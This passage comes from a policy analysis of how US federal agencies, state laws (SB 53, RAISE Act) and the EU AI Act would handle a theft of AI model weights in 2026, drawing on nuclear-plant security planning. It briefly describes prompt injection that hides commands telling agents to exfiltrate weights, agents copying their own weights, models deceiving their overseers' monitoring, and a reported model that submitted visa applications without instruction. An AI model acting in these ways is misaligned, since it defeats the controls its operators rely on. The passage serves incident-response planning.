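For power plants, the proposed text also omits the list of four goals, including the goal of integrating the licensee's response with other responses, and the table of responsibilities for each initiating event. Power plants would still need a responsibility matrix, and their planning would still have to result in coordinated responses, but the NRC would no longer prescribe the event-by-event table that makes gaps easy to see. The general section of Appendix C, which covers fuel-cycle facilities and others,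 would keep both the goals and the table.

Another part of the proposal would give police a much larger role. At present a plant needs at least ten armed responders of its own. Under the proposal, each plant would work out the number it needs, and with the NRC's approval it could rely entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site. A plant that did so would have to:

- describe in its contingency plan what the outside responders would do, in enough detail for the NRC to judge whether the site was adequately protected;
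- design the site to delay attackers until those responders arrived;
- decide in advance how to compensate if they were unavailable;
- give them information about the facility and offer them regular training.

The licensee would also have to include the police when it evaluates the performance of armed responders. For any company that chose to depend on the police, this would in effect reverse the NRC's 1978 decision to relieve licensees of testing outside forces. A company that can't persuade its local police to take part in exercises would have a weak case for relying on them.

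The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) said that the proposal would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists and was clearly meant to save them money. The NRC said its rules would still provide reasonable assurance of safety and security. Under the proposal, a plant that relied on police would have to explain the outside response in its contingency plan more fully than any plant did in 1978, while a plant that kept its own guards could write a less detailed plan than it does now.

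### Using a plan that the licensee cannot read in full

Licensees can share information with the FBI more easily than the FBI can share it with them. The NRC told licensees in 1999 that FBI agents held Top Secret clearances and could receive classified information and Safeguards Information. The NRC also considered that the FBI and local police had a need to know a site's security plans, so a licensee could show them the plans after explaining the rules for storing and handling them.

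The notice did not discuss what clearance a site's security manager would need to read the FBI's plan. The rules on classified information allow licensees with the right clearance to receive information up to the level of Secret, but the NRC says Top Secret information "may not be forwarded to licensees". If part of a federal plan is Top Secret, a licensee cannot get that part from the NRC, even if its employees hold clearances.

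Liaison can partly solve this problem. An FBI coordinator who has read both plans can ask a site to keep a certain road clear without explaining that a special team will use it. The site then writes the instruction into its procedures, and a guard with no clearance can follow it. This depends heavily on the coordinator noticing the conflict and remembering to ask again when the federal plan changes.

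Written agreements provide firmer information about response times. The 2026 proposal would require power plants, as far as practicable, to keep up-to-date agreements with law enforcement agencies that include the agencies' estimated response times and capabilities. Audits would have to cover response commitments by federal as well as state and local agencies. An estimate of 40 minutes, for example, would help a licensee plan for how long its own staff must cope alone, even if the agency won't reveal what it will do on arrival. "As far as practicable" allows for an agency's refusal, in which case the licensee would have to plan for a longer wait.

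Joint exercises can expose conflicts that neither side would find on paper, such as two groups planning to use the same gate. In their memorandum, the NRC and the FBI committed to testing their procedures, equipment and staff. According to the NRC, FBI headquarters staff also stressed that the field offices would welcome the chance to observe or join licensees' drills. An exercise does not require anyone to hand over a secret plan, but it tests only the parts that the agencies are willing to act out. Under the NRC's proposal, power plants would hold two tactical response drills a year instead of four. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually, although every plant would still stage at least one a year.

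Staff also have to be able to consult protected information quickly. Under the current rules, computers that hold Safeguards Information cannot be connected to a network, and the NRC must approve the technology used to discuss the information by telephone. The 2026 proposal would let staff view it over a suitably protected network and discuss it using commercial equipment that meets a federal encryption standard. The NRC proposed the change mainly to reduce the burden on reactor designers. It could also help during an attack, when a supervisor may need to check an agreement with the FBI that is stored only on a computer in a locked office on the other side of the site.

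## The US government's role in AI incidents in late 2026

As of December 2026, a developer that discovers a theft of its model weights can identify several federal agencies with a role in the response, but no published federal plan coordinates those roles. AI companies also have no equivalent of the FBI coordinators who wrote a plan for each nuclear site.

### General arrangements for cyber incidents

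Copying weights over a network is a computer intrusion, so the ordinary federal arrangements for cyber incidents apply. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the response to significant incidents among three lead agencies. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation, which includes identifying the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security leads in helping the victim find out how the intruder got in and limit the damage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes tracking wider threats and looking for ways to weaken the attacker's capabilities.

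President Obama issued the directive in 2016, before the creation of CISA, the agency that now does Homeland Security's part of the work. President Trump's main order on AI security, Executive Order 14409, does not mention the directive and leaves the agencies' existing legal authority intact. A planner can reasonably start from the directive's division of responsibilities but should confirm it with the local FBI field office, since the directive was not written for AI companies.

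CISA takes reports through an online form. Druga's *CISA announces enhanced cyber incident reporting form* describes its questions about malware, hacking techniques, deception of employees and insider threats. CISA uses the answers to connect related attacks and warn potential targets, and it "strongly encourages" any organization with a cyber incident to report it. The answers would help CISA understand how a thief got in, but CISA would learn much less about what the stolen model can do, which a hospital or bank would need to know to prepare.

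The general arrangements also do not settle who would make some decisions that arise only with AI, such as whether to tell a developer to stop offering a model that was stolen, and how dangerous the stolen copy is.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations to prepare the federal government for AI emergencies, including the theft of model weights. The government has since acted on several, though often in a weaker form.

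One proposal was for the government to place auditors with privileged access to security information inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Under the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026, the companies hire the auditors themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is different from checking whether someone could steal the weights.

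Wasil and colleagues also proposed a permanent emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in a crisis. The Super Intelligence Force has the coordinating role, but its first assignment is to write recommendations. Another proposal was regular drills of the government's response, to find weaknesses in its plans before a real emergency. Federal agencies now recommend drills to AI companies, but there is not yet a federal plan for stolen weights to test.

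### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary review of new models before release. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", which depends on how capable the model is in cyber operations. The NSA director decides using a classified benchmarking process, after consulting other officials.

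If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The developer and the government can also jointly choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

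If the NSA tested a model in the review before it was stolen, the government knows roughly what the thief has, and officials can start warning people without waiting for an assessment. If the developer never submitted the model, officials have to rely on what the company tells them. Even a company that takes part in the review may not learn how serious the NSA would consider the loss, because the government decides which assessments to share.

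The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes possible gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if the government defined covered models too narrowly. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. The order requires protections for models during a review, including measures against disloyal insiders, but developers should still plan for the possibility that an agency will notify them of a breach of its systems.

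The review may not cover the models a thief would most want. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argues in *Under the Radar* that the order covers only models intended for release. Companies use their newest models internally first, and the institute estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the public ones. A foreign government that stole one could have better cyber capabilities than the US agencies defending against it. The institute suggests extending the voluntary review to internal models, requiring companies to give the government access to them, or having companies report regularly on what the models can do.

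The order's statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the order does not call for a response plan for stolen weights. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction would not cover a spy who copied the weights without using AI, although existing computer crime laws would still apply.

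The order also directed the Treasury Department to form, with AI companies and infrastructure operators, a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software vulnerabilities and coordinates the distribution of patches. If a stolen model was good at finding vulnerabilities, the developer could run its own copy, list those the thief was likely to find and send the list to the clearinghouse. The order does not assign the clearinghouse this task, so a developer would have to arrange it in advance.

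NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued three days later, is more relevant to theft. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. These measures would mainly help prevent a theft, though a company that already worked with the NSA would at least know whom to contact after one.

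### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models through a process the order did not describe. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute. Mythos was the company's most powerful public model, and Fable was a version with reduced capabilities in areas such as cyber operations and biology. The letter's terms, which the institute took from a reportedly leaked copy, also barred access for any entity outside the United States and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

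Lutnick invoked the Commerce Department's export control powers. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when both parties are in the United States. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. The institute's account fits that practice but does not identify the regulation, so it is hard to tell how far the power would reach in another case.

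Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards on their cyber capabilities. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China and Russia could use the models. Concern about Mythos was already high in Washington. The day before the letter, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) quotes the remark and also cites an Associated Press report in which an unnamed official said that Mythos had found weaknesses in secure government systems during a testing exercise. Neither account shows that these tests led to the restriction.

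Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone, including Americans and its trusted partners. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access, while the institute and Blaze News describe a restriction on foreigners that led the company to disable the model. American customers lost access under either account, but the difference matters to a developer writing a plan, because an order to shut a model down needs no interpretation, whereas a ban on foreign users leaves the company to work out whether it can keep serving anyone.

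The Commerce Department began easing the restriction on 26 June, when it allowed Anthropic to provide the models to specific trusted partners and their foreign employees. It cited "progress" on safeguards and on the risk that the models would reach adversaries. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

No published plan had described this response. Executive Order 14409 described a voluntary system, and its section on frontier models authorized no mandatory licensing or approval before release. But that limit applied only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserved the agencies' existing powers. A careful lawyer might have noticed that the Commerce Department could still act, but could not have known that a jailbreak would be the trigger or what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

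The case involved no stolen weights, but a similar letter after a theft would bind the developer and leave the thief free to use the copy. It could also cut off defenders who were using the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, as the June letter cut off Anthropic's trusted partners. And it could remove some of the people carrying out the response. The institute says more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. If the engineer who knows how the stolen model works is a foreign national, the company might have to take that person off the investigation the day the letter arrives. A response plan should therefore name a deputy who could lawfully continue the work.

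### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. ExecutiveGov attributes its creation to an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, but according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), that order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and communications. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* also describes the order as a change of terminology, and adds that Trump's post did not indicate the group's authority or oversight duties.

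The Force's leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. Jay Clayton, the chairman, is Director of National Intelligence, so he heads the office that leads on intelligence under the 2016 directive. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management. A company may have reason to follow an instruction from the Force because one of these officials could act on it, but the company would need to ask which agency's powers the instruction relied on.

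Townhall (2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force would review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend ways to improve the government's response, including by using its existing powers. The Force's charter also calls for addressing threats without overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Before his appointment as head of the Force, Clayton argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI.

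On 8 October, Kupor said the government still had to work out plans for notification, communication and action. A developer that discovers a theft needs to know these parts of a federal plan most.

At about the same time, the Force told developers that they must report incidents immediately. It was reacting to Anthropic's disclosure of several unintended actions by its models, including visa applications that a model had submitted to the State Department during tests. The Force called notification and repair of harm a critical national security duty that is "not optional", according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24. The statement covered any security breach, which read literally includes stolen weights, but it specified no penalties for late reporting.

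The Force then began work on the procedure it had already told companies to follow. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Stolen weights could come under cybersecurity or model control, but the Force did not list them separately.

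At the same meeting, Michael was assigned to design a way for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the system should give the government early warning, and that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg.

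Two days later Clayton said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk. The Force would have little reason to consider them if every developer already had a legal duty to report. The October statements most plausibly mean that the administration expected immediate reports and would be angry not to get them, but had not yet created a general federal rule requiring them. A developer that waited would face political risk in addition to any legal risk under other laws.

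The sources also disagree about when the Force's recommendations are due. When Trump announced the group, Townhall reported a 120-day deadline, which would fall on 1 February 2027. Gold and Stan count the 120 days from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, which gives 12 February. A company that reviews its plan in early February may need to repeat the review two weeks later.

The Force obtained some firmer dates on 3 December, when it met representatives of the companies that had signed the accord. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee meet by then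 to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord as nonbinding.

These commitments deal mainly with what models do without permission. The White House's summary gave no date for Michael's reporting system and no plan for stolen weights. Its one substantive assessment was that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Force had yet to release its own report on risks and the role of government.

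Congress may change the arrangements again. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would expand safety incident reporting. A group of business leaders has called for mandatory reporting and for federal authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some House members have formed a caucus that plans to assess incidents quickly, using contacts in industry and the intelligence community. A developer dealing with a theft in 2027 could therefore hear from congressional offices as well as the agencies.

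### The Justice Department task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche established the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, about three weeks before the department announced it. The new task force absorbed an AI task force that his predecessor had announced in January. The FBI and the department's National Security Division, which would investigate a theft by a foreign state, both have representatives on it.

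*The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, by the law firm Bracewell (2026), lists functions that are mostly internal to the government. The task force organizes criminal and civil enforcement, recommends priorities, and develops guidance on prosecutions and on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. It is the Justice Department's main point of contact for the Super Intelligence Force, but the memorandum does not make it a channel for companies to report incidents, so a developer would still report a theft to the FBI.

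If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. ExecutiveGov reports that they can skip this step in urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. An ongoing theft of model weights would seem to qualify on both grounds, so the new notification step should not delay the first hours of an investigation.

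Reporting could also expose the developer to an investigation of its own conduct. The Super Intelligence Force's targets include companies engaged in unlawful conduct as well as foreign states and criminal groups. Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, has said that the FTC is investigating AI companies over incidents in which their systems allegedly acted without permission, according to Townhall. FBI headquarters stressed in the 1990s that its planning visits to nuclear sites were not audits, whereas the Force has warned AI companies that it won't tolerate late reports or inadequate corrective action. The warning may persuade some companies to report sooner, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to review each report closely before it goes out.

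### The NIST and NSA centers

NIST and the NSA each have a specialist center for AI security. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA dated October, lists them as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at NIST and the Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA. They appear to be the same centers that documents from earlier in 2026 call the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Center. A response plan written in the summer may therefore list the right office under its old name.

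The guidance mainly concerns control incidents, such as an agent copying its own weights without instructions. If a hacker copied the weights, or tricked an agent into copying them, that would be a cybersecurity incident. The monitoring alert might look the same in each case, and the company might not know for days which kind of incident it was. It makes sense to tell the FBI and CISA as well as the two centers, and to correct the description later.

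NIST is also still working out what each company involved in an incident should do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The future work listed in the report includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use AI models. If thieves took a model's weights from a cloud company's servers, for example, the developer and the cloud company would currently have to settle by contract who preserves the logs and who calls the government.

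### What a developer can plan on

The table applies to a theft of weights discovered in December 2026. "Settled" means a developer can identify the responsible agency and the general source of its authority, even if it can't predict how fast the agency will act. "Partly settled" means an agency has a relevant role or power, but its use in such a case is unclear. "Unknown" means a developer can't predict from public information who would act.

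| Function | Status | What a developer can know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Partly settled | The FBI and CISA take reports of intrusions, and the NIST and NSA centers take voluntary reports of control incidents | Whether Michael's system will replace these channels, and whether reporting will become mandatory |
| Investigate | Settled | The FBI investigates computer crime, and the Justice Department task force coordinates related cases | How soon agents will arrive, and whether the developer will also face an investigation |
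| Warn others | Partly settled | CISA warns potential targets of cyberattacks, and the Treasury-led clearinghouse helps distribute patches | Who will tell other AI companies and likely victims what the stolen model can do |
| Restrict the model | Partly settled | The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June | What would trigger a restriction after a theft, and how a company could get it lifted |
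| Act abroad | Unknown | The FBI leads on identifying a foreign thief, and intelligence agencies can support it | Who would decide on diplomatic pressure or an operation against the thief's servers, and whether the developer would hear of it |

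## What guidance and law ask of AI developers after an incident

A developer can learn from public documents what the authorities expect it to do after a theft of model weights, but it can't know in advance how the Commerce Department or an intelligence agency will react. In the United States, the main documents are the laws of California and New York and the voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Companies that offer models in the European Union also have duties under its AI Act.

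The American documents only partly address theft. The October practices cover AI agents that act without instructions, and the two state laws require developers to report stolen weights only after someone has been hurt.

### The definition of an SI control incident

In an SI control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have imposed that measure to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge. The policy can be unwritten, so an agent that reads an unlocked payroll database could cause an incident even if no rule mentioned payroll. National Law Review lists examples outside the cyber domain, including unauthorized payments and messages to outsiders. The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident but carried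 a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The definition covers an agent's action only if it is "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes some thefts of model weights. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might hide a command on a web page telling any AI agent that reads it to send the weights to a certain address. If the developer's agent obeys, the agencies class the result as an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the attacker gave the instruction. They also take this view of a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that somebody deliberately built into it. The definition also excludes theft by an intruder who copies the files himself.

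TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. Mitiga sells security services to the kind of company he says the agencies overlooked, but he has a point, because an organization attacked by an agent has to deal with the intrusion no matter who prompted the agent.

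NIST's general guidance on cyber incidents, Special Publication 800-61, still covers the excluded incidents. NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems for its planned update of that guidance, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until the update appears, a developer planning for theft has to start from the general guidance and use what it can from the October practices.

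### Preparing for and detecting a theft

The agencies sorted the ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Many measures in the first two stages work against human thieves as well as agents.

Under the technical practice on preparation, operators give agents the least access they need, discard each computing environment after one use, and send network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only approved addresses. Such a gateway would also obstruct a hacker trying to send out a large file. Operators should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and it is sensible to assume the same of hackers.

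The organizational practice covers drills, a scale for scoring incident severity, outside auditors, risk assessments before each training run or group of runs, and a channel for reports from outside the company. The channel may be the most useful of these if weights are stolen, since the first sign of the theft could be a tip from outside. If the tip goes to a customer service inbox, it may be days before anyone with authority reads it.

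To detect incidents, the agencies advise operators to monitor four layers: the model, its harness (the software that connects it to its tools), the host computer and the network. They also advise operators to keep agents away from the monitoring logs and to test their monitors by attacking them. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys that trigger an alarm when accessed. A canary might be a file of fake passwords that no legitimate process opens, so it would detect an intruder as readily as a misbehaving agent.

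The TechRadar article objects that the four layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent acts. This matters for theft because a thief using an employee's login may look like that employee at all four layers. The agencies do refer readers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

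### Preserving evidence and restarting safely

The recommended practice for preserving evidence is close to what a theft investigation needs. Operators should preserve the model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), computing environments and network logs, as far as an investigation requires. The logs should be time-stamped and tamper-resistant. After a theft, they could show how much data left and by what route. Investigators could also compare the preserved weights with a suspicious model that turned up later.

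The comparison could also matter in court. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) notes that weights may qualify as trade secrets. If a thief used carefully chosen queries to reconstruct a model approximately, the developer would have to show that the result substantially derived from the original, which may require new technical methods.

Companies often delete logs too soon to use them in investigating a theft. A TechRadar article puts the typical retention period at 90 days. If a thief took a model in January and nobody saw the copy running until June, the logs of the transfer would be gone. Keeping all logs forever can create privacy problems, because they can contain customers' conversations. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their deletion schedules and privacy duties with the agencies' practices before an incident. It also notes that the agencies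 did not address legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer's internal investigation out of a lawsuit. A company that wants this protection should have counsel direct the investigation from the start.

The other practice for the response stage is to stop the activity. Operators should automatically shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials they used, and close hidden routes back into the system. After a theft, revoking credentials is the most urgent step because the thief may still be able to log in.

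According to the TechRadar article, the practice calls for organizations to revoke only the credentials they control. If the thief also holds an access token for the cloud company that hosts the weights, that company may have to cancel it. The response plan should name the person at the cloud company who can do this at night.

Before restarting, operators should rebuild their systems from verified copies of the weights and software, then check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. Verification matters after a theft because an intruder who could copy the weights might also have altered them. Operators should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. For a theft, staff could send a dummy file the size of the stolen weights along the thief's route and check whether it triggers an alarm.

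After an incident during training, part of the recovery practice is to avoid methods that reinforce the agent's behavior or make later misbehavior harder to detect. This has little use when a human outsider steals the weights, because the model did not misbehave.

### Whom the practices ask a developer to tell

The last three practices deal with notifying affected parties, the government and the public. Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' own responders. As National Law Review summarizes it, this practice covers organizations that have already suffered an intrusion. After a theft of weights, a developer also needs to warn likely victims whom the thief has not attacked yet, so it has to add them to its plan itself.

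A company should first meet its legal reporting duties, including any to CISA. It can then send voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses to the NIST and NSA centers. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. If an outside hacker stole the model, the developer would have neither of these to report, but it could still tell the centers what the model can do.

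The agencies want companies to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. After a theft, a company may have good reason to wait, because the thief could learn from an announcement that the company has noticed.

Developers face no penalty for ignoring the practices, but National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The article's main author belongs to a NIST consortium task force, so she may tend to rate NIST's influence highly. But courts have few other official documents to consult when deciding what a careful developer would have done.

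### California's SB 53

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is better known by its bill number, SB 53. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and there are four kinds:

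- unauthorized access to the weights, or their alteration or exfiltration, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

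Most misuse would fall far below the reporting threshold. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded human control. A developer would therefore have nothing to report if a gang closely directed its model through a fraud, even if the losses passed $1 billion.

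The law's definition of property includes intangible property, but the theft of a very valuable model's weights by a human hacker probably would not count as a billion-dollar loss in itself, because the model would have done none of the three things. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property loss either, so a developer could lose billions in market value without reaching the threshold.

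The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only when it results in an injury. If a developer learned that a thief meant to use the stolen model against a hospital the next day, the 24-hour rule, read literally, would not require a call to the police, because nobody had been hurt yet. Any responsible company would call anyway, and its response plan should provide for notifying the authorities before the law requires it.

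The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

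Developers may be able to meet California's reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if it doesn't require any report to California. Once a developer tells the Office that it wants to use the designated document, meeting the federal standard satisfies the state duty, and failing to meet it violates state law. A document that is voluntary under federal law could become binding on a developer that chose to use it.

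The October practices look like a poor candidate because they provide for voluntary reports of a different category of incident. The mandatory reporting that the Super Intelligence Force is considering could be a better one, depending on its terms.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and legislators introduced an agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

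New York's original version would have covered more thefts. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it defined a safety incident as an event that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it listed the compromise or release of model weights as one cause. If a hostile government had copied a model that was very good at designing pathogens, the developer would probably have had to report the theft before anyone was injured. The New York Legislature's amendment replaced this definition with California's four kinds of incident, which gave developers a single definition for both states but gave up the early notice of dangerous thefts that the original would have required.

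New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as in California. JD Supra suggests that companies may design their procedures around the New York standard, which would make sense for any company subject to both laws.

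Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that names a first, second and third contact for inquiries from the office and other government bodies. These contacts could be valuable in a theft, because the government may be the first to find out. An intelligence agency that discovered a stolen model abroad could call one of them, if the office was willing to share the name.

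New York, like California, exempts incident reports from disclosure under its public records law, including copies that the office sends to other government bodies. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that frontier developers must report incidents regardless of revenue, yet the clause on penalties for failing to report mentions only large developers. It is therefore less clear what penalty a smaller developer would face for not reporting.

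New York also lets developers comply with a federal scheme instead of its own, on nearly the same conditions, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. A response plan that treated the two states' provisions as identical would miss this step.

Other state laws may add to these duties, and a complete plan would need a separate check of Illinois's SB 315.

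### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Legal 500, these provisions are aimed at safety harms rather than the confidentiality problems typical of a security breach.

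The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about stolen weights. Providers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The code gives "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example, and the brackets around "self" suggest that this covers copying by an intruder as well as by the model. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

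After the first report, signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A theft of weights has no clear end point, so a company would want the AI Office to accept the company's criterion for ending the response. Otherwise, it could have to keep sending updates for years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. A company that has not signed still has a general duty under the Act to report serious incidents, but it could argue that a theft with no known harm does not count as one.

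The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, far more than the penalties in California and New York. The Act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
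|---|---|---|---|
| When is a theft of weights reportable? | If death or bodily injury results | If death or bodily injury results | Under the code, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| When is misuse reportable? | If a catastrophic risk materializes | If a catastrophic risk materializes | If it causes serious harm of a listed kind |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 5 days for stolen weights, 2 to 15 days for other incidents |
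| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority under the 24-hour rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority under the 24-hour rule | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

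### Copied weights with no known harm

Suppose a large American developer confirms on Monday, 11 January 2027, that an outside hacker has copied the complete weights of its newest model. The developer does business in New York and Europe and has signed the EU code. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not used the copy.

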